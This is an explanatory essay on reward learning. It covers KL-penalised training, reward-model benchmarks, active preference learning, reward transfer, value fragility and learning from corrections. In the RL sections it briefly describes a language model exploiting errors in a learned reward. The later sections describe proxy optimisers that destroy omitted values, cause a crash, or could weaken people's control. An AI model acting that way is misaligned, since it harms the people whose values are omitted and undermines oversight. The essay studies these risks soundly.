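Now suppose the reward model gives the three answers 0, 1 and 10 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The order is the same, so best-of-n makes the same choice from any set of samples. Penalised training does not lead to the same policy. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and λ is 1, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r:

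| Recommended route | Probability with rewards 0, 1, 2 | Probability with rewards 0, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 0.09 | 0.00005 |
| Sure route | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| Risky route | 0.67 | 0.9998 |

If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the exaggerated gap raises the average true reward from 1.58 to 2.00. But it also raises the divergence from the reference model from 0.27 to 1.10, so the penalised goal falls from 1.31 to 0.90. If the developer included the penalty to keep some variety, nearly all of that variety is gone. If the penalty was a precaution against errors in the reward model, one large error has overridden it.

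A developer can correct some of these errors by changing λ. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so doubling λ undoes it. But no value of λ corrects the rewards 0, 1 and 10. Raising λ to 6.8 returns the risky route's probability to 0.67, but the ferry and the sure route then get 0.15 and 0.18 instead of 0.09 and 0.24.

The uses therefore tolerate different changes to the reward:

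| Change to the reward | Best-of-n | Penalised training | Filtering with one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an amount that depends only on the prompt | Harmless | Harmless | Can change the result |
| Multiply all rewards by the same positive number | Harmless | Changes the result unless λ changes too | Can change the result unless the threshold changes too |
| Stretch or shrink some gaps but keep the order | Harmless | Changes the result | Can change the result |

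### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which mostly tests whether the model ranks answers correctly. Based on the table above, this accuracy should predict performance with best-of-n sampling better than performance with reinforcement learning, and experiments by Malik and colleagues support this.

The RewardBench 2 benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. In five areas, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would get 25%. The sixth area also tests the size of the gaps between scores. If the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, for example, every correct colour should score above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct colours.

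For best-of-n, Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. They used each of 113 reward models to pick answers and measured how good the chosen answers were. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

Researchers trained the same language model with 17 different reward models, using a common reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. The language model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training. A version trained by DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the language model to about the DPO level, so a more accurate reward model made little difference above a basic standard.

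Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse than this, and often failed to improve the language model at all. These were built from a different language model than the one being trained. Reward models trained on a different range of prompts also did worse. Changing the penalty weight did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to follow the recipe for a good reward model, starting from their own language model, instead of simply downloading the reward model with the highest score. They used only one starting language model for these tests, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

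Earlier work, including Wen and colleagues' tests, suggested the same conclusion. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model gradually, making answers more likely if they score above the model's current average. If all the answers the model is likely to write get almost the same score, each adjustment is tiny. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward variance to measure how much the scores differ. This is the variance of the reward over the model's own answers to a prompt.

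Suppose a language model recommends the sure route and the risky route equally often, and almost never the ferry. If the rewards are 0 for the ferry, 1 for the sure route and 2 for the risky route, the reward variance is about 0.25. Raising the sure route's reward to 1.99 keeps the same order and range, but the variance falls to about 0.000025, and the first adjustment towards the risky route is 100 times smaller. Best-of-n would work equally well with either set of rewards. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

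They also proved that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The result applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. In a simplified model where each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as it scores one good answer far above all the others.

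To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model served as the true reward and supplied the preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a standard data set. They made a sixth from the true reward by shrinking the gaps between answers' scores without changing their order. Before training the language model, they put all the rewards on the same overall scale.

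| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, no own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
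| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate reward with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on the data set's answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlations partly reflect the choice of reward models, since one was designed to be accurate but raise the true reward slowly. Razin and colleagues note that other sets of reward models can give different results.

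For about the first two passes, training on one learned reward even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training on a learned reward, however, the true reward levels off sooner and may start to fall as the language model exploits errors in the scores. High variance alone isn't enough, either. In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

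The best reward model in that experiment also varied from one language model to another. A reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's typical answers and almost equal scores to another's. This could partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results when they combined a reward model and a language model of different origins.

A developer could increase the variance by widening the gaps between the rewards for common answers. But when training includes a penalty, this also changes the policy that training moves towards, as in the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 10.

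### Choosing which answers to compare

Researchers have also tried active learning for language models. Ellis and colleagues' method, tested on Reddit comments, takes the intended use as an input. The newer methods below have fixed rules and differ in whether they target the reward or the policy.

Most of these rules need an estimate of how uncertain the reward model is. A common approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure how much they disagree. The prompt-only shift can distort this measure. If one model scores the three routes 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 0, 1 and 2, they agree about every comparison, yet each route's scores have a standard deviation of 2.1. A learner that asks about the answers with the most uncertain scores would then ask about differences that no comparison can resolve. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that researchers often overlook this problem, and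 adds a term to the training loss that keeps scores centred near zero.

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty about a reward, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three preference datasets. No method was best in every case. The size of the starting model and whether it had already been trained to score answers mattered more than the choice of method. The paper measures accuracy and whether the stated probabilities match how often people choose each answer. It does not test whether better estimates lead to better questions or better policies.

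A recent result from robot control suggests that a reward model that predicts preferences better may not produce a better policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tracks uncertainty over a small set of directions, usually 200, instead of all the parameters of a neural network. It updates this estimate after each answer without retraining on the old ones. Across 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method predicted held-out preferences at least as well as four alternatives and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble. But policies trained on the resulting rewards performed about the same whichever active method had chosen the questions. The paper leaves open whether the method would work for reward models as large as those used for language models.

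Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim only at the order of the answers. For each pair, their learner estimates the difference in reward and a margin of error, and asks about the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − |estimated difference|.

If the estimated rewards for one pair of answers differ by 5 with a margin of error of 3, and those for another differ by 0.5 with a margin of error of 1, the better answer is clear only in the first pair. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty would still select the first pair for labeling, while Zhao and Jun's rule would select the second. They proved that, in an example with d separate differences, all equal to 1 except one, which has a small value ε, their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels, compared with d/ε² for a rule based only on the margins. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about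 200 labels compared with 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Their rule also predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than five alternatives on a public data set about helpful and harmless answers. In a best-of-8 test on 1,000 new prompts, it chose better answers on average according to two other reward models, although some of the differences may have been due to chance. These tests trained only the reward model's final layer.

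Learning the order of the rewards is the right target for best-of-n, but penalised training also depends on the gaps between them. Even for best-of-n, the rule may use too many questions on near-ties, which take the most labels to settle and matter least. Zhao and Jun defend learning the whole order by arguing that a reward model should do more than identify the best answer. This is reasonable, since the best possible answer may not be among the n samples. They leave open how their method affects a language model trained on the reward.

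The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that evaluates its method by the resulting policy. The team trained a language model with 9 billion parameters while collecting comparisons of its latest answers. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks estimates the probability that one answer would beat another. The method then selects the pair for which the networks' estimates vary most. The prompt-only shift cancels in each probability, so it doesn't affect which pair is selected. In one example, the method would compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment."

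The model trained on fewer than 20,000 comparisons beat the original model as often as one trained conventionally on 200,000. Choosing better pairs to compare explains only part of this tenfold reduction. The conventional method collected all its comparisons before training, and a version that chose pairs at random but updated continually already did much better. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but this extends fitted curves well beyond the data. A larger reward model supplied all the preferences and judged the final answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction would remain with real people.

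In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection did not reliably produce a better language model than random selection. They also collected comparisons during training, but used DPO, which has no separate reward model. Their active method first picks the prompts for which the language model's answers are most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. They tested it on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several automated judges. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

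Active selection did help when Oh and colleagues trained the smaller model Gemma-2B to avoid harmful answers. Some runs with random selection badly damaged the model's general abilities. Its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, whereas with active selection it changed by less than half a point. This damage was not visible in the win rate against the original model, which with a weak judge could exceed 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

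The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Asghari and colleagues' learner selects comparisons where its estimates of people's choices disagree. The method that Oh and colleagues tested favours pairs that the language model already separates widely, and the model may have been able to predict people's choices between those pairs. Oh and colleagues' result is strong evidence against that rule for models of this size, but it doesn't rule out other ways of choosing comparisons. They suggest that random selection does well because a language model's own answers provide varied and informative comparisons. A more elaborate rule then has to save enough human effort to justify its extra computing time, which is more likely when each comparison needs an expert.

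## The objection from open-ended tasks

At p = 0.9 the courier can ignore the exact value of x, because it has only one decision to make and no possible x changes that decision. A general-purpose agent will face many kinds of decision that nobody can list in advance. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* prepares for this case, on the expectation that people will at some point give an AI system a reward function and tell it to optimise that function in a large, open-ended domain. A difference between rewards that has not mattered to any task so far may then change the best decision in the next one.

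### Each new task can only shrink what may be ignored

Two rewards are interchangeable for a task set only if they are interchangeable for every task in it. If gᵢ(R) is the best policy for task i under the reward R, the set tolerates R₂ in place of R₁ exactly when

gᵢ(R₁) = gᵢ(R₂) for every task i.

A new task adds a condition to this list and removes none, so the ambiguity tolerance of the set can only stay the same or shrink.

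A courier who works at p = 0.5 needs to know whether x is above 8. If it also starts working at p = 0.4, it needs to know whether x is above 10 too. A third depot at p = 0.9 gives it nothing more to learn about x. But if p can be anything from 1/3 to 0.8, then for any two values of x, the best route differs in some task. At p = 0.442, for example, the best route is different for x = 9 and x = 9.1, so the courier can't safely ignore any difference in x.

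This objection applies most strongly to methods that ask fewer questions by focusing on one environment, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledged about their own method. Their food-collecting robot had no reason to ask about the pear, which was out of reach. If someone removed a wall and the pear came within reach, the robot would have no information about how much its owner likes pears.

### When the transition dynamics change

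A new task may involve the same outcomes with different probabilities. Suppose a learner has watched the courier with x = 10 choose routes at p = 0.5 and has swapped the values of a good and a bad trip. The mistake is harmless at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.9 the learner takes the sure route for 4 when the risky route is worth 9, so its regret is 5. This learner chooses correctly only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. It wrongly takes the risky route below that range and the sure route above it.

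Skalse and colleagues proved that such errors can be as bad as one likes. Let R₁ be the true reward, τ₁ the transition dynamics where the learner gets its data, and τ₂ the dynamics where it will act. Choose any numbers L(s, a) at all, one for each state and action. Then some reward R₂ differs from R₁ only by successor redistribution under τ₁, which moves reward between an action's outcomes, and yet satisfies

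E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂

for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

The proof is short. For the courier, let g and b be the learned values of a good and a bad trip. To match the data at p = 0.5 and give the risky route an expected value of L at p = 0.9, they must satisfy

0.5g + 0.5b = 5 and 0.9g + 0.1b = L.

Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so these equations have a solution for every L. Setting L to 1 gives the swapped values. Setting it to 100 gives g = 123.75 and b = −113.75, which fit the data at p = 0.5 just as well.

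The theorem covers any data that a learner could compute from a Q-function, including demonstrations by optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts. It therefore applies to the common robotics practice of learning a reward in a simulator and using it on a real machine with slightly different dynamics. No theorem is needed if the robot encounters mostly different states in the two environments, because the learned reward in the new states then depends mainly on how the learning algorithm generalizes.

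The result allows rewards of any size, but a small change in the dynamics can do much harm only if the rewards are enormous. If p moves from 0.5 to 0.51, the learner can value the risky route at 1 only if it values a good trip at −195 and a bad one at 205. If it knows both values lie between 0 and 10, its estimate for the risky route must stay between 4.9 and 5.1. A modest change in a one-step task is then fairly safe, though small errors may add up over a long task.

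The theorem also requires a reward that varies with the outcome. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. But this restriction does not always rule out swapped values, because a state can record the outcome. Suppose the courier enters one state after a good trip and another after a bad one, and each state has its own reward. The reward now depends only on the state, but route choices at p = 0.5 still fit the swapped values. Evidence about the outcomes themselves, such as a judge's preference for a good trip over a bad one, does expose the swap.

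### What stays ambiguous when any environment is possible

The most open-ended task set contains every possible environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a learner could still ignore in that case. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition dynamics and discount factor. For rewards that depend only on the state, they found that two rewards are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Subtracting each reward's lowest value and dividing by its range makes equivalent rewards identical, which gives a way to check for equivalence.

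For the courier, this turns the values 0, 4 and x into 0, 4/x and 1. The two routes tie when p equals 4/x, which is 0.4 when x is 10. The units and the zero point are arbitrary, but everything else about the values affects some decision.

Amin and Singh also showed that an experimenter who can build any environment needs few of them. The experimenter has the agent choose between pairs of states and repeats this with the chosen states until only the best remains. The same procedure finds the worst state. In every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. Adjusting α after each choice quickly locates the value at which the agent is indifferent. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

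For the courier, five well-chosen values of p would locate the tie to within 0.01. The small number of experiments is less impressive in larger problems, because each experiment reveals the agent's choice in every state. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, the method needs about 26 environments, but the last six alone involve almost 6,000 choices. The method also requires that the agent never make a mistake.

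Experimenters usually have less freedom than this. In a second setting, they can only put up walls in a maze. An agent that always walks to location A may value only A, or it may also value location B, which lies on the way. If the agent goes to B in a maze where A is at least 11 steps away and B at most 4, then it values B too. In a test on a 10×10 grid with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, Amin and Singh tried many combinations of a single maze and a standard rule for picking a reward. Even the best combination had a largest error of more than 5.

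*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that earlier researchers had mostly aimed to reproduce good behaviour in the environments they had observed, not in new tasks.

The objection applies even if the task set doesn't include every environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that a reward transfers exactly to a full-dimensional set of transition dynamics only if the learner knows the reward up to a constant. Such a set can be small, but it must allow the transition probabilities to vary in every direction. Exact transfer is a strict standard here because the agent gets a bonus for varied behaviour, so it takes better actions more often instead of always. The right mix of routes therefore depends on x at every p, even at 0.9, where a courier without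 the bonus could ignore x.

### Strong optimisation and omitted values

Greater ability, like a longer list of tasks, makes more of the reward affect decisions. If no van can reach an island, the reward for deliveries there doesn't affect a courier's decisions until the courier has a boat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument of this kind in 2009, in *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had done either. Yudkowsky concludes that losing any one of several such values would leave the future almost worthless, though he doesn't claim this of every value. He relies on a long series of earlier essays for the full defence.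 The examples show how one omission could be disastrous, but not how common such omissions would be.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized this worry as a theorem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps increasing that proxy for as long as it can. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

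Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 7, 5 and 5, for a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the system maximizes it by raising both to 7.07 and letting the other two fall to zero. The proxy rises from 8 to 14.1, but the designers' total falls from 18 to 14.1.

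The theorem gives conditions under which optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually take the person's utility below any chosen level. Moving the world far enough in any direction must either be impossible or make the person's utility as low as you like. This holds, for instance, if each attribute matters less and less the more of it there is, under some further conditions on how the attributes combine. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the example, the floor at zero limits the loss to 3.9.

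In this model, the robot never stops and the proxy omits something entirely. This differs from an objective that includes everything but gets the weights slightly wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth raised this point against the model in 2026, and they also study objectives with slightly wrong weights. They call an agent's values catastrophic if ever stronger optimisation, by any method, drives the true value to its lowest possible level.

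Their simplest result is that if there are finitely many states, each with a true value below a perfect score of 1, an agent can have catastrophic values while being wrong about only one state. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. It agrees with people that letting both trains run straight is worth 0.9, and that the two settings where one train turns are worth 0.7 and 0.4. But it values the setting that makes the trains collide at 1 when the true value is 0, so a strong optimiser will cause a crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and an error in one of them would be enough. If people regard some states as perfect, the agent has to be wrong about more states, because it must also value every perfect state below 1.

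This result shows that a test of how often the agent agrees with people will pass some catastrophic agents unless it requires agreement on every state. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an agent, since that depends on which mistakes training tends to make. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is stronger in this respect because it applies to every proxy that omits an attribute, but it requires the special conditions above.

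### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Researchers also disagree about whether an agent has to learn a reward for such an open-ended set of tasks. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, Paul Christiano describes two ends of a range. An ambitious learner works out what a person wants over the very long term. It could keep pursuing their goals after their death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow learner works out what the person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a software bug without adding new ones.

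Christiano finds the ambitious approach appealing in theory but very hard. People are unsure what they want in many of the cases that matter, and their answers to simple questions are often inconsistent. The learner would also have to extrapolate to technologies nobody has foreseen and to questions such as which creatures deserve concern. He doubts that there is always a single fact about what a person wants. *What is narrow value learning?* adds that people may not yet have developed standards for judging situations unlike any they have seen. More feedback about old situations couldn't supply those standards. The essay defines the narrow alternative as producing the wanted behaviour in a limited domain without expecting it to generalise.

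The objection is that narrow learning may not be enough. A sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. They will then need the machine to evaluate outcomes they did not consider when they taught it.

Christiano replies that narrow learning can probably do more than it first appears to. People have clear goals that help with almost anything else they might want, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding their own wishes better. A machine could pursue these goals ingeniously and let people decide later what to do with the results. It could also help people deliberate without knowing in advance what they would conclude, and it can keep asking questions as its work changes. People who get good help with each short-term goal may be able to carry out very sophisticated plans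 themselves. Christiano expects effective narrow learning to make even superintelligent systems much easier to control, though he says the relationship between the two is poorly understood.

This reply replaces a broad reward with a few concepts that must be reliable across all tasks. A machine that leaves the big decisions to people doesn't need to learn their views on population ethics, but it does need a reliable concept of what it means for them to stay in control, as the Arbital essay acknowledges. That concept must also work across an open-ended set of tasks, because a clever machine may find ways of weakening people's control that nobody thought to mention. The reply reduces how much the machine has to learn, but a mistake in what remains would be serious.

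### Errors that matter to some task but cost little

Even if every value of x matters to some task, it may not matter much. Suppose p is equally likely to be anything from 1/3 to 0.8, and the courier thinks that x is 8:

| True value of x | Share of tasks with the wrong route | Regret in the worst task | Average regret per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12% | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 21% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 36% | 2 | 0.36 |

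If x is really 9, the courier chooses the wrong route only when p is between 0.444 and 0.5. At the lower end of that range the two routes are almost equally good, and at the upper end the regret is 0.5. The average regret over all tasks is about 0.03. A small error in the estimate of x affects few tasks and causes little regret in each, so when the true x is close to the estimate, the average regret grows roughly with the square of the error.

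This is a good answer to the claim that a learner needs the whole reward exactly, but it does not justify errors like the swapped outcomes, which lose an average of 1.33 per task over the same range. Like Ellis and colleagues' method, it also requires some idea of which tasks will come up.

A few high-stakes tasks can dominate the average. Suppose one trip in a thousand carries urgent medicine at p = 0.49, and all the rewards on that trip are 10,000 times as large. A courier who thinks x is 8 when it is 9 loses 4,100 on that trip. This averages 4.1 per trip over the thousand trips, which is far more than 0.03. If nobody can recover from the loss, averaging it over other trips makes little sense anyway.

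The average is also misleading if someone chooses the tasks with the courier's error in mind. A rival who knows that the courier takes x to be 8 can give every job a p just below 0.5, which makes the regret close to 0.5 each time.

An agent's own choices can have the same effect as a rival's. Suppose the courier with the swapped outcomes may pick its depot, with p anywhere from 1/3 to 0.8. It picks p = 1/3, where it expects the risky route to be worth 6.67, and gets 3.33. The best choice was p = 0.8, worth 8, so the regret is 4.67 instead of the average of 1.33. A courier who takes x to be 8 when it is 9 would correctly choose p = 0.8 and lose nothing. Freedom to choose makes an error worse if the error makes bad options look attractive. This is why the single mistake about the railway is so dangerous, even though it would hardly affect an agent that set the switches at random.

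### Rewards built from shared features

New tasks often combine familiar things. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the same weights apply in every task, so the number of unknowns doesn't grow with the number of tasks. The equations behind the changed-dynamics theorem then help the learner. A Boltzmann-rational expert's choices at p = 0.5 show only that the risky route is worth 5. If choices at p = 0.9 show that it is worth 9 there, the learner can infer that a good trip is worth 10 and a bad one 0, and can work out the right route for every other p.

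The environments have to differ enough. Suppose the learner's second reading is off by up to 0.1. With the second depot at p = 0.9, the gap between a good and a bad trip lies between 9.75 and 10.25. With the second depot at p = 0.51, it could be anything from 0 to 20. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards* gives a similar example, in which two experts in different environments are both nearly optimal under the learned reward, and the two environments together contain enough information to determine the true reward. The learned reward still does badly under a third set of dynamics, with a loss of about 4.8.

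*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee for the worst task as well as the average one. Before the learner chooses where to ask for demonstrations, it cycles through a fixed set of environments until its estimate is reliable. After n rounds, its greatest loss in any of these environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. The initial cycling phase takes longer with more environments, but in the experiments it could be much shorter than the theory requires. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

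For environments outside the set, the same rate holds only up to an error that more demonstrations can't remove. This error comes from parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any available environment. If every training route avoids schools, for instance, the learner can't infer how much the expert minds driving past one.

The guarantee also assumes that the designer has listed the right features and knows how reliable the expert is. The paper shows that a wrong figure for reliability adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour. A missing feature is harder to deal with. Suppose the courier's features are speed and damage to the parcel, and the company replaces its vans with drones. People may care a lot about noise, but no setting of the two weights can express that. A powerful courier that optimises only for speed and avoiding damage is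 then in the same position as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, with noise as the omitted attribute.

### Limiting what the agent can affect

An agent that can't reach the island doesn't need to learn the reward for going there. Designers can create the same effect by restricting what the agent may change.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how well this works in their model. If the recommendation system has to leave diversity and well-being at 5, it maximises the proxy by moving revenue from 1 to 5 and engagement from 7 to 5. The designers' total then rises from 18 to 20, the highest possible, whereas unrestricted optimisation of the same proxy lowered it to 14.1. In general, if the attributes that the proxy omits stay fixed and the proxy values the others correctly at those fixed levels, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the person.

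The attributes that need protecting are the ones nobody mentioned, and a designer who could list them all could have put them in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite attempts to avoid this problem by penalising any large change to the world, but they expect such penalties to remain hard to make reliable. A general penalty also discourages useful changes. Restricting an agent to permitted changes, as Zhang and colleagues did, requires a complete model of what each action would change, which an agent may not have outside a small simulation.

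Designers can instead limit how hard the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues favour this, and give the example of a quantilizer, which picks at random from some top fraction of its options. Suppose a railway has 1,000 possible settings and the agent wrongly gives the highest value to one that causes a crash. A maximiser always chooses that setting, whereas a quantilizer that is equally likely to pick any setting in the top 10% has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it.

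That is a large improvement, but one crash per hundred decisions is still far too many for a railway. Picking from a larger fraction makes crashes rarer but the average setting worse. The protection also depends on bad settings being rare among the ones that look good. If the agent overvalues a whole group of settings because its reward lacks a feature, most of the top 10% may be bad, and choosing among them at random helps little.

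## Learning more of the reward as new tasks arrive

A learner that faces an open-ended set of tasks can learn each part of the reward when a decision first depends on it, rather than learning the whole reward in advance. The courier, for example, can wait to learn more about x until someone sends it to a depot where x matters. How well this works depends on how many corrections the learner needs, how much harm it does before it gets them, and whether anyone notices that a new decision depends on something unknown.

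### Counting the surprises

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a learner that does a series of tasks for the same person. The person wants it to maximise θ + R, where θ is the reward for what they care about in every task, such as health, money and keeping the law, and R is the reward for the current task. The learner is given R but not θ. For example, R might reward a self-driving car for completing a parallel park, while θ includes courtesy to other drivers. A car that maximises only R may park neatly but block in the neighbouring cars.

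In each task the learner proposes a policy. If the policy's expected return, measured as a discounted average per step, is more than ε below the best possible, the person is surprised and shows the learner the best policy. Otherwise, they accept the proposal and show nothing.

The learner assumes that each component of θ lies between −1 and 1, and then works as follows:

1. It encloses all the values of θ that are still possible in the smallest ellipsoid that contains them.
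2. It plans each task as if θ were at the ellipsoid's centre, c.
3. After a surprise, it cuts the ellipsoid in half through the centre, keeps the half that agrees with the person, and encloses that half in a new ellipsoid.

The learner knows which half to keep because the person's policy is better than its own by more than ε under θ + R, but no better under c + R. Subtracting one comparison from the other removes R and leaves

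(θ − c) · (f* − f) > ε,

where f* and f list how often the person's policy and the learner's policy visit each state.

With d unknown components, each cut shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). The cuts never remove the rewards very close to θ, so the volume can't shrink forever. The number of surprises is therefore at most

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. It holds for any number of tasks in any order, even if an adversary picks them. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features, regardless of the number of states.

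The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any learner's number of surprises grows at least in proportion to d · log(1/ε). An adversary can ask about one component at a time and set the task reward so that the learner's remaining uncertainty is split evenly around a tie. The learner then has about an even chance of being wrong, and each answer only halves its uncertainty about that component. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this argument guarantees only 5 surprises on average, so the gap between the two bounds is wide.

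The courier has only one unknown, so its ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose x is really 10, ε is 0.1, and the courier acts on the midpoint of the values still possible:

| Delivery | Courier's assumed x | Courier's choice | Person's response | Values of x still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 8.5 | Risky | Accepts | 5 to 12 |
| p = 0.45 | 8.5 | Sure | Corrects it, since the risky route is worth 4.5 | 9.11 to 12 |
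| p = 0.385 | 10.56 | Risky | Corrects it, since the risky route is worth 3.85 | 9.11 to 10.13 |

At p = 0.45, the correction implies that 0.45x is more than 4.1, so x is above 9.11. Each correction removes at least half of the interval, and once x is within 0.125 of the midpoint, no value of p can produce a loss above 0.1. The interval starts as 5 to 12, so the courier can cause at most five surprises in total.

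This answers part of the objection from open-ended tasks well, because nobody has to list the tasks in advance and the learner needs corrections only about the parts of the reward that come up.

### What the limit on surprises leaves out

Limiting the number of mistakes doesn't limit the harm from each one. In the paper's model, the assumption that θ lies between −1 and 1 also keeps each loss small. But the trip with urgent medicine has rewards 10,000 times as large. To fit everything between −1 and 1 and still notice the same small losses on ordinary trips, the learner has to make ε 10,000 times smaller. With d = 10, this raises the limit only from 1,065 surprises to about 3,090, but any one of those surprises could still be on the medicine trip.

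The person can prevent that harm by checking each proposal before the learner carries it out. A surprise then takes up their time but causes no damage. But they have to check every proposal, including the good ones, and be able to recognise a bad one. The paper says that a policy's shortfall arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't notice it. That is reasonable for a slightly inconvenient route, but much less so for a plan whose harm appears later.

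The guarantee is also weaker when the person is often absent. If they notice only one in ten of the courier's mistakes, the courier still needs at most five corrections, but it makes ten mistakes on average for each correction, so it could make about 50 mistakes in total.

In practice, the person may see only one run of a policy, and a good run may be lucky. The paper therefore includes a version in which the person objects to a single action if its expected return is more than ε below the best. The person then demonstrates what to do from that point, because a demonstration from a fresh start might never reach the same situation. To average out chance, the learner collects a batch of corrections before each cut, which multiplies the limit by roughly 1/ε².

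Both versions assume that the person's corrections are right. Suppose x is 10 and the courier correctly takes the risky route at p = 0.5, but the person carelessly insists on the sure one. The courier concludes that x is below 7.8 and permanently rules out the true value. The guarantee from Bajgar and colleagues allows for random errors, but it covers a single environment and assumes that the person's level of reliability is known.

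People may also be unsure what they want when a task is new, which is when this kind of learner needs their input. For example, a customer who has never had a very fast delivery may not know how much they would value one. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options whose rewards the person is still discovering. They warn that methods that assume people choose nearly optimally can fail in this case.

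### Choosing tasks that expose mistakes

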